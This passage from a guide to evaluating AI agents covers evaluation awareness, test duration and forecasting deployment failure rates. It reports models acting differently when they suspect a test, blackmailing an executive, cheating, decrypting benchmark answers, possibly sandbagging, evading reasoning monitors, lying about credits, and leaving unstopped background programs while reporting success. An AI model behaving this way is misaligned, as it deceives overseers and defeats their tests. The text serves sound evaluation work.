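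Before running any tests, the tester should write down the finding to be checked and the standard it must meet. "Model A takes too much more often than model B" might meet the standard if it holds in all four forms and in at least eight of ten wordings of each, but exact percentages will rarely stay the same across versions. By this kind of standard, the five models' tendency to avoid disaster in Chicken holds between the story and the bare game in the table above. Claude 4.5 Opus's willingness to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma does not, so that result doesn't justify describing the model as cooperative in general.

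If a finding fails the check, the tester can still report it for the form in which it appeared. Reporting it matters most when harmful behaviour appears only in the working simulation. The bare game may not have allowed that behaviour, so its absence there is no reason to dismiss the failure. The tester should then read the simulation transcripts with someone who knows the purchasing process and ask whether the real system would give the agent the same opportunity.

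## When the agent recognises the scenario as a test

A model may recognise that it is being tested even when a simulation includes the right agents, tools and conflicts. This recognition is called evaluation awareness, whether or not the model states it. It may lead the model to behave more carefully than it would in real use, or to aim for the behaviour the tester appears to want. Repeating the test does not correct this, because every run is distorted in the same way.

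Suppose an agent cheats in 20% of runs when it takes the situation to be real and in 4% when it takes it to be a test. If it recognises 80% of simulated runs as tests and mistakes 5% of real runs for tests, it will cheat in 7.2% of simulated runs and 19.2% of real ones. If the next version recognises 95% of simulated runs but is otherwise identical, it will cheat in only 4.8% of them. The tester would report that cheating had dropped by a third, although the rate in real runs would still be 19.2%.

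### Three measures that disagree

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. To measure detection, they gave a separate copy of the model a whole transcript and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. To measure stated awareness, they used a monitor to search the model's reasoning for explicit statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend). They used another monitor to search for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will oversee or grade the work.

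They compared real ChatGPT conversations with conversations replayed in deployment simulation and with conventional tests. The table shows the percentage of transcripts that met each measure.

| Transcripts | Classified as a test when asked | Stated awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1 | 0.007 | 0.076 |
| Tests for scheming (secretly working against the developer) | 99.99 | 26.8 | 61.9 |
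| Tests for reward hacking | 100 | 1.2 | 76.0 |
| SWE-Bench, public coding tasks | 100 | 0 | 29.1 |
| MonorepoBench, private coding tasks | 99.5 | 0 | 16.9 |
| AIME, competition mathematics | 99.9 | 0 | 1.5 |
| OpenAI-Proof QA, private questions | 98.9 | 0 | 0.8 |

The zeros for coding, mathematics and question answering are unsurprising, since those are not alignment tests. The 26.8% for scheming is harder to interpret, because nearly all of it comes from one of 15 tests, in which the model had a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation. In eight of the others, GPT-5.2 never said that it was being tested. In one of those eight, a prisoner's dilemma, the detector classified every transcript as a test, but metagaming appeared in only 0.33%.

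A tester who only searches the reasoning for words like "this is a test" will miss many cases where the agent recognises one. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) treats stated awareness as a lower bound on actual awareness. It notes that models which don't reason before answering mention a test less than 1% of the time, though their behaviour doesn't clearly suggest that they are unaware. The detector probably overestimates awareness, because it read the finished transcript and was asked whether it showed a test, while an agent halfway through a task has seen less and may never consider the question.

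Researchers can also use a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates a property from the model's internal activity. In all six models studied in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a probe separated test prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test prompt gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen deployment prompt, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A working probe shows that the model's activity contains information that distinguishes the two sets of prompts, but the model may not be using it. The probe may also be detecting a difference between the sets other than whether the prompts are tests.

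### What gives a test away

Williams and colleagues read the detector's reasoning and found that it relied largely on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users trying out the model's abilities or wanting help with school assignments.

Removing a file name is easy, but it may not help for long. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that larger models rely less on format and more on the situation the text describes. A long agent run also has many more places where an invented detail can look wrong, and agents' transcripts seem easier to identify as tests than other text. In a 2025 benchmark of 1,000 transcripts, which *EvalDetectBench* builds on, leading models reached an AUROC of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on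 agents' transcripts.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, distinguishes clues in the environment from clues in the task. Testers can fix an environment clue, such as an email archive in which every message is spotless, but task clues are harder to remove. If a company has never let an agent control its whole payment system, an agent suddenly given that control has good reason to suspect a test, however convincing the software looks. The institute accepts that some task clues may be unavoidable, because many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet.

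### Whether recognition changes behaviour

The best-known evidence comes from a blackmail scenario designed by Lynch and colleagues. In one version, they told Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test or a real deployment. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the scenario was real, compared with 6.5% of those where it said the scenario was a test.

That is a large gap, but the runs were grouped by what the model said about the scenario, which the researchers didn't control. Something in the chain of thought, such as noticing how conveniently the affair had come to light, could have led the model both to call the scenario a test and to avoid blackmail. A model's statements about its own beliefs can also be wrong. The gap is a good reason to suspect that recognising a test affects behaviour, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect.

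To show how recognising a test affects an agent's behaviour, an experiment has to change only the model's belief that it is being tested. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, came close to this by adding one line to the start of a prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The task tempted the agent to cheat. With the extra line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days and covered one environment, and peralice calls it tentative.

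If the result holds more widely, it makes models harder to compare. Fable 5.1 cheated 1.7 times as often as Fable 5.2 without the line and 7.6 times as often with it. Fable 5.2 cheated less in both cases, but a buyer who saw only the second comparison would think it far more honest than its predecessor. Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on most of peralice's other purpose-built traps, but it exploited unintended flaws in the grading of an ordinary coding task.

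Recognising a test can also make an agent behave worse. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers, so its score in those cases did not measure how well it could search.

Recognising a test can also make an agent look less safe than it is. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), models that often metagame respect warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Those tests would overstate the failure rate, so testers can't correct for evaluation awareness by raising every simulated failure rate. OpenAI still finds such tests useful for ranking models, but recognition can affect one model far more than another, as it apparently did with the two versions of Fable.

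Monitors can roughly estimate how much recognition influences a decision. Williams and colleagues had a monitor score the influence of metagaming from 0 to 100. The average was 72.7 for reward-hacking tests and 0.08 for real conversations. Most of the difference arises because metagaming is rare in real use. Dividing each average by the share of transcripts with metagaming gives about 96 for the tests and 67 for real conversations. All these figures rest on a monitor's interpretation of the model's reasoning, and there was no comparison run to show what the model would otherwise have done.

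An agent's behaviour may also shift when its reasoning doesn't mention a test. Across 32,000 runs with six models, *eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k* found that test-like wording in the prompt predicted changes in refusals more reliably than the models' stated awareness of being tested. The result is a correlation, and no single clause added to the prompt had a clear effect by itself.

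### Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the safety document published with the model, includes a measure of whether the model internally treats an audit as a test. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

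cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how recognition changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The objection is fair. A model that notices a test and then double-checks its arithmetic could count towards the 43%, and so could one that notices a test and decides not to steal a password. The experiment by peralice offers a small part of the missing answer, because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, explains.

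GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's system card, as quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort. That figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 43% because the methods differ. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests, so a low rate of stated awareness is now weaker evidence that a model doesn't recognise tests.

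thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra recognised some biology tests and deliberately or otherwise underperformed on them. This is a guess. One outside evaluator found large improvements in the same area, and a model can do badly on a test for ordinary reasons.

### The case that recognition is harmless

A model could recognise every test and still behave exactly as it would in real use. cheema calls this evaluation invariance, and Anthropic's published principles ask Claude to aim for it. Recognising a test would not make such a model's results any less valid.

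Telling Fable 5.1 about the benchmark hardly changed its cheating, and there are two possible explanations. Its behaviour may not depend on whether it recognises a test, or it may have treated the scenario as a test all along, so that the added line gave it no new information. To distinguish between these, the tester needs a version of the scenario that the model treats as real. One way is to start with replayed conversations that a detector classifies as genuine, add a sentence about testing to half of them, and confirm that the sentence changes the detector's classification. If the model's behaviour still stays the same, there is much stronger evidence that recognising a test doesn't affect it, at least on that kind of task.

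### Four remedies

Using real prompts is the best-supported method. The replayed conversations in the table were almost as hard to identify as the real ones, although GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had taken part in, which is the easiest case. The method also worked when GPT-5.4 continued conversations from GPT-5.2. The forecast was 2.7 statements of awareness per 100,000 replies, and the rate after release was 2.2. But old prompts cover only situations that users have already brought to an agent, so they can't show what an agent will do with a permission that no earlier agent had.

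A tester can instead write new scenarios in a realistic format. ivanov, who designs tests for scheming, reports making them indistinguishable from production data. ivanov also points out that a model may suspect a test everywhere, including in real use. This doesn't make the test less predictive as long as the model can't tell tests from real use. However, a scenario that deceived last year's model can't be relied on to deceive this year's, and OpenAI expects to have to renew the realism of its tests for each generation of models.

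Developers can also keep material about tests out of the training data, a measure discussed in *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, but this is unlikely to be enough. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a researcher describes removing every example that showed awareness of being tested from one stage of training. Awareness still rose during the short training run that followed. The speaker expects the same in any modern model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. A company that buys a finished model can't filter its training data.

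The last option is to suppress the model's recognition of the test by finding the pattern of internal activity that accompanies it and subtracting that pattern during the test. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, misaligned behaviour became more common, which suggests that recognising the test had made the model behave better. With a later model, suppression reduced stated awareness but had little effect on misalignment. That might mean the model was behaving consistently, or that it still recognised the test but had stopped saying so. Subtracting a pattern can also disturb other abilities, so the tester should check whether subtracting random patterns of the same strength changes behaviour as much. The method requires access to the model's internals, which most companies don't have.

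### Sorting tests from real work

Anyone with some real transcripts can check whether a scenario is recognisable as a test. The UK AI Security Institute used its own staff's sessions with Claude Code, a coding agent, and a company could likewise start with its own staff's sessions. The company needs permission to use the transcripts and should remove personal details first.

1. Collect about 100 real transcripts and 100 simulated ones, with similar tasks and lengths. The same model should have produced both sets. Otherwise the sorter may recognise each model's writing style, a problem that *EvalDetectBench* identifies and corrects for.
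2. Cut each simulated transcript just before the decision the test is about, and cut the real ones at similar points. This limits the sorter to what the agent could have known. Remove anything the agent never saw, such as logging labels.
3. Shuffle the transcripts and give each to a fresh copy of the model, or to a more capable one. Ask for the probability that it comes from a test, and for the details that suggest so.
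4. Calculate the AUROC. With 100 transcripts of each kind, guessing will usually produce a score between 0.42 and 0.58.
5. Fix the details that the sorter names most often, run the scenario again, and repeat the sorting.

The tester should set aside some real transcripts and a second sorting model for the final round, because revising the scenario several times against one sorter may remove only the clues that sorter detects.

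If the score stays high, the tester can check whether the environment or the task is responsible by putting ordinary tasks from real work into the simulated environment and sorting those transcripts against the real ones. If the sorter can still tell them apart, the environment needs more work. If it can't, the original task is revealing the test. For the retailer, an instruction to "maximise fill rate at any cost" might be enough to reveal it, and the tester could replace that instruction with the targets that the stock manager really uses.

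Agents will still recognise some tasks as tests because nobody yet gives them those tasks in real use. Testers can still use such a scenario to show that a failure can happen, and can add a sentence mentioning testing to half of the runs to see whether the agent's behaviour changes. They should not use the failure rate from those runs in a forecast without evidence that the agent behaves the same way when it believes the task is real.

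## Choosing how long the test runs

A test can have the right agents, tools and scenario and still end before anything goes wrong. Longer use gives an agent more chances to fail, even if the risk at each step stays the same. A tester can correct for this with a short calculation. The risk at each step can also rise as the agent works, and no calculation based on short runs can reveal that.

### A constant chance of failure

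Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of failing at each step, however long it has been running. If *p* is that chance and *n* is the number of steps, the share of runs that fail is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

About 1% of 10-step runs fail, but 63% of 1,000-step runs do. A company that tested the agent on 10-step tasks and deployed it on 1,000-step tasks might think the agent had got worse, even though each step is as reliable as before.

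Short runs will do in this case, provided there are enough of them to measure *p*. But a fairly reliable agent may not fail at all during the test. Suppose the tester sees no failures in 100 agent-hours, where an agent-hour is one agent working for one hour. If the true chance of failure were 3% per hour, this result would happen only about 5% of the time. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the chance is below about 3% per hour. For any long test without failures, dividing 3 by the number of agent-hours gives this upper limit.

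That limit is too loose to predict whether an agent will fail during a month of deployment. An agent that works around the clock for 30 days runs for 720 hours. With a 3% chance of failure per hour, it is practically certain to fail at least once, while at 0.001% per hour it would get through more than 99% of months without a failure. A test with no failures is compatible with both rates. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of months contain a failure, the tester would need 59 months without one, or about 42,000 agent-hours.

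### A rising chance of failure

If the chance of failure per hour is constant, 42,000 one-hour runs are as informative as 59 runs of a month each. Suppose instead that failure is impossible for the first 10 hours and then has a 5% chance per hour. Fifty 2-hour runs would produce no failures, and adding more 2-hour runs wouldn't help. Two 50-hour runs use the same 100 agent-hours, but 80 of those hours come after the first 10 hours of a run, so the probability of seeing at least one failure is 1 − 0.95⁸⁰, or about 98%.

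Several things can make the chance rise:

- **The context fills up.** Every message and tool result adds to the text the agent has to work from. When that text exceeds what the model can read at once, the software has to cut or summarise it, and the summary may leave out a spending limit that the agent read in the first hour.
- **Memory accumulates.** Many agents keep notes between sessions, and a wrong note can mislead them for weeks. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs and found that agents had kept and reused wrong information in 74 of them.
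- **The surroundings change.** Some changes come from outside, such as a software update. The agent causes others itself, as when the retailer's stock agent fills the warehouse and the cash-flow agent starts delaying its orders.
- **Agents adapt to one another.** In Vaid's largest experiment, for example, cheating rose from 11% of agents to 30% over three rounds.

Some of these processes depend on how much the agents do rather than how many hours pass. The context fills as text accumulates, and agents adapt through exchanges with one another. For the retailer's order splitting, the number of purchasing cycles probably matters more than the hours.

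Showing that the chance of failure per step rises as a run goes on is harder than it sounds. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) concludes that success falls faster than a constant chance of failure would predict, based on 23,392 runs by ten models on tasks of four lengths. Average success was 76.3% on short tasks, 59.8% on medium ones, 50.5% on long ones and 52.1% on very long ones. The results for Qwen3 30B fit the conclusion well. It completed 75.8% of the short tasks and 22.2% of the long ones, which had about four times as many steps, so a constant chance of failure per step predicts 0.758⁴, or 33%. But for the ten-model average, the same calculation predicts about 34%, well below the actual 50.5%, so the evidence across all the models is weaker than the Qwen3 30B results suggest.

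Longer tasks may also be harder from the start. GLM-4.5 Air ended 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones before finishing the first part of the task. An agent that fails that early has had little time to fill its context or collect bad notes. Comparing short tasks with long ones therefore mixes the effects of length and difficulty. It is better to follow the same task over time and record when each failure happens.

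*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) describes a mechanism that could make errors cluster. Each step that departs from the usual route to a solution makes the next step 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too. If nothing else carried the error forward, this effect would shrink to about 5 points after two steps and 1 point after three. It therefore explains a burst of errors better than it explains a risk that keeps growing for hours.

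### Fifteen days in a simulated town

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns for 15 days each. Every town had ten agents, more than 40 locations and over 120 tools, including tools for theft, assault and arson, which the rules forbade. Agents had to keep earning energy, and any that ran out died and took no further part. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth used all four. The researchers work for Emergence AI, which sells AI agents and so has a commercial interest in the subject. The crime counts below come from the company's *Emergence World* web page.

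| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Course of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | No crimes throughout |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | Crimes still rising on the last day |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | All agents dead after about 4 days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | All agents dead within 7 days |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | A steep rise in crimes, then a plateau |

Akkil and colleagues describe the increase in crimes in the Gemini town as nearly linear. A constant chance of failure would produce the same pattern, so the crime counts are not good evidence that the chance rises over time. The Gemini town had about 46 crimes a day, almost the same rate as the Grok town while it lasted, so a four-day test would probably have found about as many crimes in each.

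The deaths are a better example of a late failure. GPT-5-mini's agents neglected the actions that would have kept them alive, but they died only as their energy ran out. A short test that counted crimes would have made their town look almost as safe as Claude's, because they committed only two. A failure can go unnoticed in the same way in any deployment with a reserve that slowly empties, such as a budget or a stock of spare parts.

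The plateau in the mixed town shows how easily a tester can misread a count. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the behaviour had run its course or that the agents had begun to restrain themselves. According to the company's web page, however, the count levelled off when seven of the ten agents died, leaving only three to commit crimes. Dividing the crimes by the number of agents still active would have shown whether the survivors were behaving better. The total is also uncertain, because the paper counts 237 crimes in this town, not 352.

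The Claude town's clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. Ten agents ran for 15 days, a total of 3,600 agent-hours. If the agents were independent, that would put the upper limit on the crime rate at about 0.08% per agent-hour, but they shared one town, so the result is closer to a single observation. The record also covers only crimes committed with the forbidden tools. It leaves out 18 cases, found in an audit of the accounts, in which agents in this town falsely claimed to have no credits when asking others for some.

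Akkil and colleagues' plots over time can largely stand in for separate short tests, which they didn't run. The towns had diverged within the first week, and by then the kind of outcome each would reach was essentially fixed, so in this experiment one week would have shown most of what 15 days did. The researchers ran each town several times and say the general pattern held, but they report figures from only one run per town.

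### Seven hours of survival and two weeks in a laboratory

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASIWorld*, put 14 agents, each running on a different model, into one survival game for seven hours. Seven hours is short, but the busiest agent took 18,439 actions in that time. Early success did not reliably predict later success. Twelve agents finished at least nine of the ten introductory lessons, but only five finished building a house and only two defeated a major enemy. A test that ended after the lessons would have shown little difference between most of the agents.

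One failure could appear only near the end of the test. The instructions said to fit a lock to the finished house, which took two units of wood and one of stone. By then, the agents had spent hundreds of actions collecting materials for the house's 37 pieces. Three of the five builders fitted the lock, but the agents running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra moved on without it. Lin and colleagues suggest that these two treated the job as done when the game's counter reached 37 out of 37. The study had no shorter version for comparison, so the same two agents might also have skipped the lock on a much smaller house. All the results come from one run, and Lin and colleagues call for repeats.

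The third long test, described in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), involved real people. Six agents had email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and control of their own virtual computers. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them misbehave. The paper describes eleven case studies.

Some of the failures depended on time. A researcher asked two agents to reply to each other's messages, and they were still doing so at least nine days later. The exchange used only about 60,000 tokens, but nothing in the arrangement would have ended it. On another occasion, a request to monitor a file led one of these agents to start two background programs with no stopping condition and report that the setup was complete. Two other agents kept ever-growing memory files about someone who was not their owner.

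A short test could have caught the start of all these failures, though not their full effects. At the end of every run, the tester should list any programs still running, scheduled jobs and growing files, and ask what would stop each one. This takes a few minutes and can reveal a problem that would otherwise take weeks to become visible.

Another failure depended on the agent's history. An agent had named six researchers, without their consent, in a published account of its first week. One of them complained, rejected each remedy as inadequate, and got the agent to delete names from its memory and agree to leave the server. Shapira and colleagues argue that the pressure worked because the agent really had done something wrong. In most short tests the agent has no history, so it would have had no past wrong to make amends for.

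Many of the other failures, such as giving a stranger 124 records of other people's emails, needed only a conversation. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, not how often they do, and they made no comparison with short runs. People prompted most of the agents' actions, and the researchers upgraded the agents' software partway through. The study is therefore poor evidence of how an agent's chance of failure changes over time when nobody intervenes.

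### Early causes and late symptoms

A test that stopped halfway through a run would often include the agent's original mistake but miss the failure it caused. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the original mistake typically came about 18% of the way through. In the runs where they could measure the gap, the visible failure typically followed after another 67% of the run.

In one example, an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for an answer. A tester checking only the outcome would have had to wait for the run to end, but one reading the transcript could have spotted the problem as soon as the agent changed the name.

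Reading transcripts can therefore replace some of the extra running time. In 72% of the failed runs, something in the transcript contradicted the mistake before the failure became visible, and the agents usually ignored it. However, a Claude model made these judgements and no human checked them. Most of the tasks were also short, and the typical gap between mistake and failure was 5.5 steps. These results support reading short runs carefully, but they can't show whether other failures begin only after days of work.

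### Why a fixed length goes out of date

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their abilities by time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's mostly software-related tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

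At that pace it grows tenfold in a year. If a company's longest test represents one day of human work, a year later its agents may be doing jobs that would take a person two working weeks. The agents would pass the old test more often, but it would no longer cover the jobs they do.

METR has had the same trouble with its own tests. In January, METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31, although it had timed people on only five of them. By April, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks, and METR could say only that the model's time horizon was between 5 and 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

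The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if there is a systematic error in the estimates of how long the tasks take humans.

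A tester should not simply copy the 27 hours. It is how long a person would need for tasks that the agent completes half of the time, not how long the agent runs. If the agent were equally likely to fail at every point in a task, it would reach 95% success only on tasks that would take a person about two hours. METR's tasks are also self-contained. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares them to work for a new employee or freelancer with little background knowledge, whereas most real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with the project. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, on OpenAI researchers' own tasks, agents succeeded 46% of the time when the work would take a person two to four hours, and 35% when it would take four to eight.

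The longest test runs should last at least as long as the agent, once deployed, will work before a person thoroughly checks its work or resets it. The tester should review that length whenever the company changes the model or gives the agent bigger jobs. A company that can't afford such a test can shorten the deployment instead, for example by restarting the agent every 50 hours if the tests lasted 50 hours. A restart clears the agent's context but leaves the memory files, the overfull warehouse and the other agents as they were.

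### Plotting failures against time

The tester should record whether each run failed and, if so, when it first failed. The tester then splits the test into periods and, for each period, divides the number of first failures by the number of runs that had not failed when the period began. Statisticians call the result a hazard. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this method to separate early risks from late ones. The table shows an invented example with 20 runs of 40 hours each.

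| Hours | Runs with no failure so far | First failures in this period | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| 10–20 | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 20–30 | 18 | 6 | 33% |
| 30–40 | 12 | 4 | 33% |

A tester who stopped after 20 hours would report that 10% of runs fail, with no sign that the chance of failure was rising. By 40 hours, 60% have failed. The chance seems to have levelled off at about 33% per 10 hours. If so, the formula for a constant chance works again from that point on. But the last row is based on only four failures, so the true figure could be from 10% to 65%.

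The tester should keep extending the runs until the chance of failure in each period stops changing. The total number of failures can't show this, because it keeps rising even when agents fail at a steady rate. If a run ends early for another reason, such as a crash, the tester should count it only up to that point and check whether the reason is connected to the failure, as it was in the town where most of the agents had died.

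Results that stay level for a while can still change later. Before choosing a length, the tester should list the events that happen only occasionally in the deployment, such as the end of a financial quarter or the first time the software has to summarise the context. The test should include each event at least once, preferably several times. If the tester can't follow one task for long enough, they can use several lengths of the same task, as *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026) does with families of tasks that require more and more steps. The individual steps should stay equally difficult.

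### Starting from a saved late state

A tester can study late failures in fewer agent-hours by saving the state of a long run and starting new runs from there. One 40-hour run followed by ten separate 10-hour continuations takes 140 agent-hours, compared with 500 for ten full 50-hour runs. The saved state has to include everything that carries over: the agent's context and memory, the files and accounts it has changed, undelivered messages, the other agents and the simulated clock.

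The continuations all share the same first 40 hours, so they show only what tends to happen after that history. If the agent wrote a wrong supplier address in its notes at hour 12, all ten continuations inherit it. Wang and colleagues judged that returning the agent to its state just before the original mistake would have prevented failure in only 35 of their 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault lay in something the agent would have repeated, such as its plan or instructions. The tester should therefore save states from several long runs, at times chosen in advance, because choosing the moments that look most interesting would exaggerate the failure rate.

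Saved states can also help the tester find the cause of a failure. The tester can restart the agent with its notes but an empty context, or with its full context but a tidy warehouse, and see which change makes failure less likely. This could help explain the missing lock in *ASIWorld*. If an agent takes over a house with 36 finished pieces and a fresh context, and still doesn't fit the lock, then hours of collecting materials didn't cause the failure.

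### Length against repetition

With a fixed budget, making each run longer reduces the number of runs. The next table shows the probability of finding at least one failure in 100 agent-hours, for three kinds of failure.

| Division of 100 agent-hours | 1% chance in every hour | No risk for 10 hours, then 5% per hour | 10% chance in the first hour, then no risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 runs of 2 hours | 63% | 0% | 99% |
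| 10 runs of 10 hours | 63% | 0% | 65% |
| 5 runs of 20 hours | 63% | 92% | 41% |
| 2 runs of 50 hours | 63% | 98% | 19% |
| 1 run of 100 hours | 63% | 99% | 10% |

No way of dividing the test time into runs is best for every kind of failure, and the tester doesn't know in advance which kind the agent has. Five runs of 20 hours are a reasonable compromise here, but only because the dangerous period happens to begin at hour 10.

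A small number of long runs also gives weak statistical evidence. If two 50-hour runs both finish without a failure, the true share of such runs that fail could still be as high as 78%. A few long runs can reveal a late failure if it is fairly common, but they give a poor estimate of how often it happens.

For these reasons it is usually best to mix lengths. With 1,000 agent-hours, a tester might start with 100 runs of 2 hours, because early failures are the easiest to find and fix. The tester could then do eight runs of 50 hours, followed by 40 continuations of 10 hours from states saved during those runs. If no run failed, the short runs would put an upper bound of about 3% on the chance of failure in the first two hours. The eight long runs would give a bound of only about 31% over 50 hours. The continuations would give a bound of about 7% per 10 hours if they were independent, but some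 share a history, so the real bound is higher.

If the long runs reveal a failure, the tester should shift the remaining budget towards continuations that begin shortly before the dangerous period. If they reveal none and the plot stays flat, short runs will give more information per hour than further long ones.

### Speeding up simulated time

A tester can simulate a quarter in less than three months by skipping the time when nothing happens, but skipping too much changes the task. At work, a supplier's reply might arrive after forty other messages, when the agent may have forgotten why it placed the order. If the reply arrives immediately in the test, the agent never has to remember.

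The simulation should therefore keep every event between an action and its consequence, even routine ones, in the right order and remove only the waiting. By default, the software that Shapira and colleagues used wakes an agent every 30 minutes to check for work, or 672 times in two weeks. Each check can add text to the context and give the agent another chance to act unwisely. A simulation that jumps from one delivery to the next would skip most of these checks.

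A test that speeds up time also has to account for how fast the agent works. If the simulated world runs 100 times faster than real time and the clock keeps going while the model works, one minute of reasoning uses up 100 minutes of simulated time. The clock should advance by the time the agent actually takes and jump ahead only when the agent is waiting.

To check whether speeding up the test changes the task, the tester can run the same two simulated days at normal speed and at high speed, several times each. If the agent fails more often at one speed, or checks old orders much less, the faster version has changed the task. Some things can't be sped up, such as conversations with real people and outside services that update once a day. The tester has to replace these with simulated versions or leave them for a trial in real use.

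## Estimating the deployment failure rate from simulated results

Even a carefully built simulation differs from deployment, so testers have to adjust the simulated failure rate to estimate how often an agent will fail in real use. Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the simulated rate, *p*, by a safety factor, *n*. They recommend a small *n* for a well-validated simulation of a constrained environment and a larger *n* for a simulation of a complex one. If the simulated rate is 0.5%, a factor of 2 gives an estimate of 1% and a factor of 10 gives 5%.

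They don't suggest values for *n*, so two careful testers could start from the same result and reach estimates that differ tenfold, with no way to tell which is better.

### Where the multiplication fails

If no simulated run fails, *p* is zero and so is the estimate, however large *n* is. The tester can multiply the upper bound instead. After 1,000 runs without a failure, that bound is about 0.3%, and multiplying it by 10 gives about 3%.

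The bound doesn't help if the test makes the failure impossible, as when the retailer's simulated ordering tool leaves no way to split an order. Ten thousand clean runs would lower the bound to 0.03%, but it would apply only to the simulated tool, not to the company's purchasing system. The tester should report the failure as untested and give no rate.

Tests can also overestimate the failure rate. Multiplying the 96% blackmail rate from the forced-choice scenario by any factor above 1 would move the estimate further from the real rate, and doubling it would give an impossible 192%. OpenAI's usual test prompts, which are deliberately difficult, also produce rates that are too high. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 6.7% of the prompts about sexual content and 16.9% of those about graphic violence. In real conversations, Williams and colleagues measured rates of 0.11% and 0.014%. The test rates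 would have to be divided by about 60 for sexual content and about 1,200 for violence to match, so no single factor would work for both.

Multiplying together a separate factor for each simplification can produce an impossible failure rate. With a factor of 3 for each of the five simplifications, *n* is 243, and a simulated rate of 0.5% becomes 122%. Multiplying also assumes that the simplifications act independently, which they often don't. Suppose an agent fails in 1% of one-day runs alone, 2% of one-day runs in a team, and 2% of month-long runs alone. Each change doubles the rate, so multiplying predicts 4% for month-long runs in a team. The true rate could be 2% if both changes expose the same weakness, or 30% if the failure spreads by copying, which requires both teammates and time.

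A few month-long runs with the whole team would be better evidence than any estimate made by multiplying separate factors. The tester would then need only one factor, to correct for the remaining differences between the runs and deployment.

### Taking the factor from past errors

The best source for *n* is a record of earlier forecasts made with the same method. The tester divides each real failure rate by its forecast to find the smallest factor that would have been large enough. If the next forecast is similar in kind to 19 earlier ones, it has a 1 in 20 chance of needing a larger factor than any of them. With only four earlier forecasts, the chance is 1 in 5.

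OpenAI's deployment simulation provides a detailed public record of this kind, although it is mostly for chat. Williams and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply in a copy of the real environment.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
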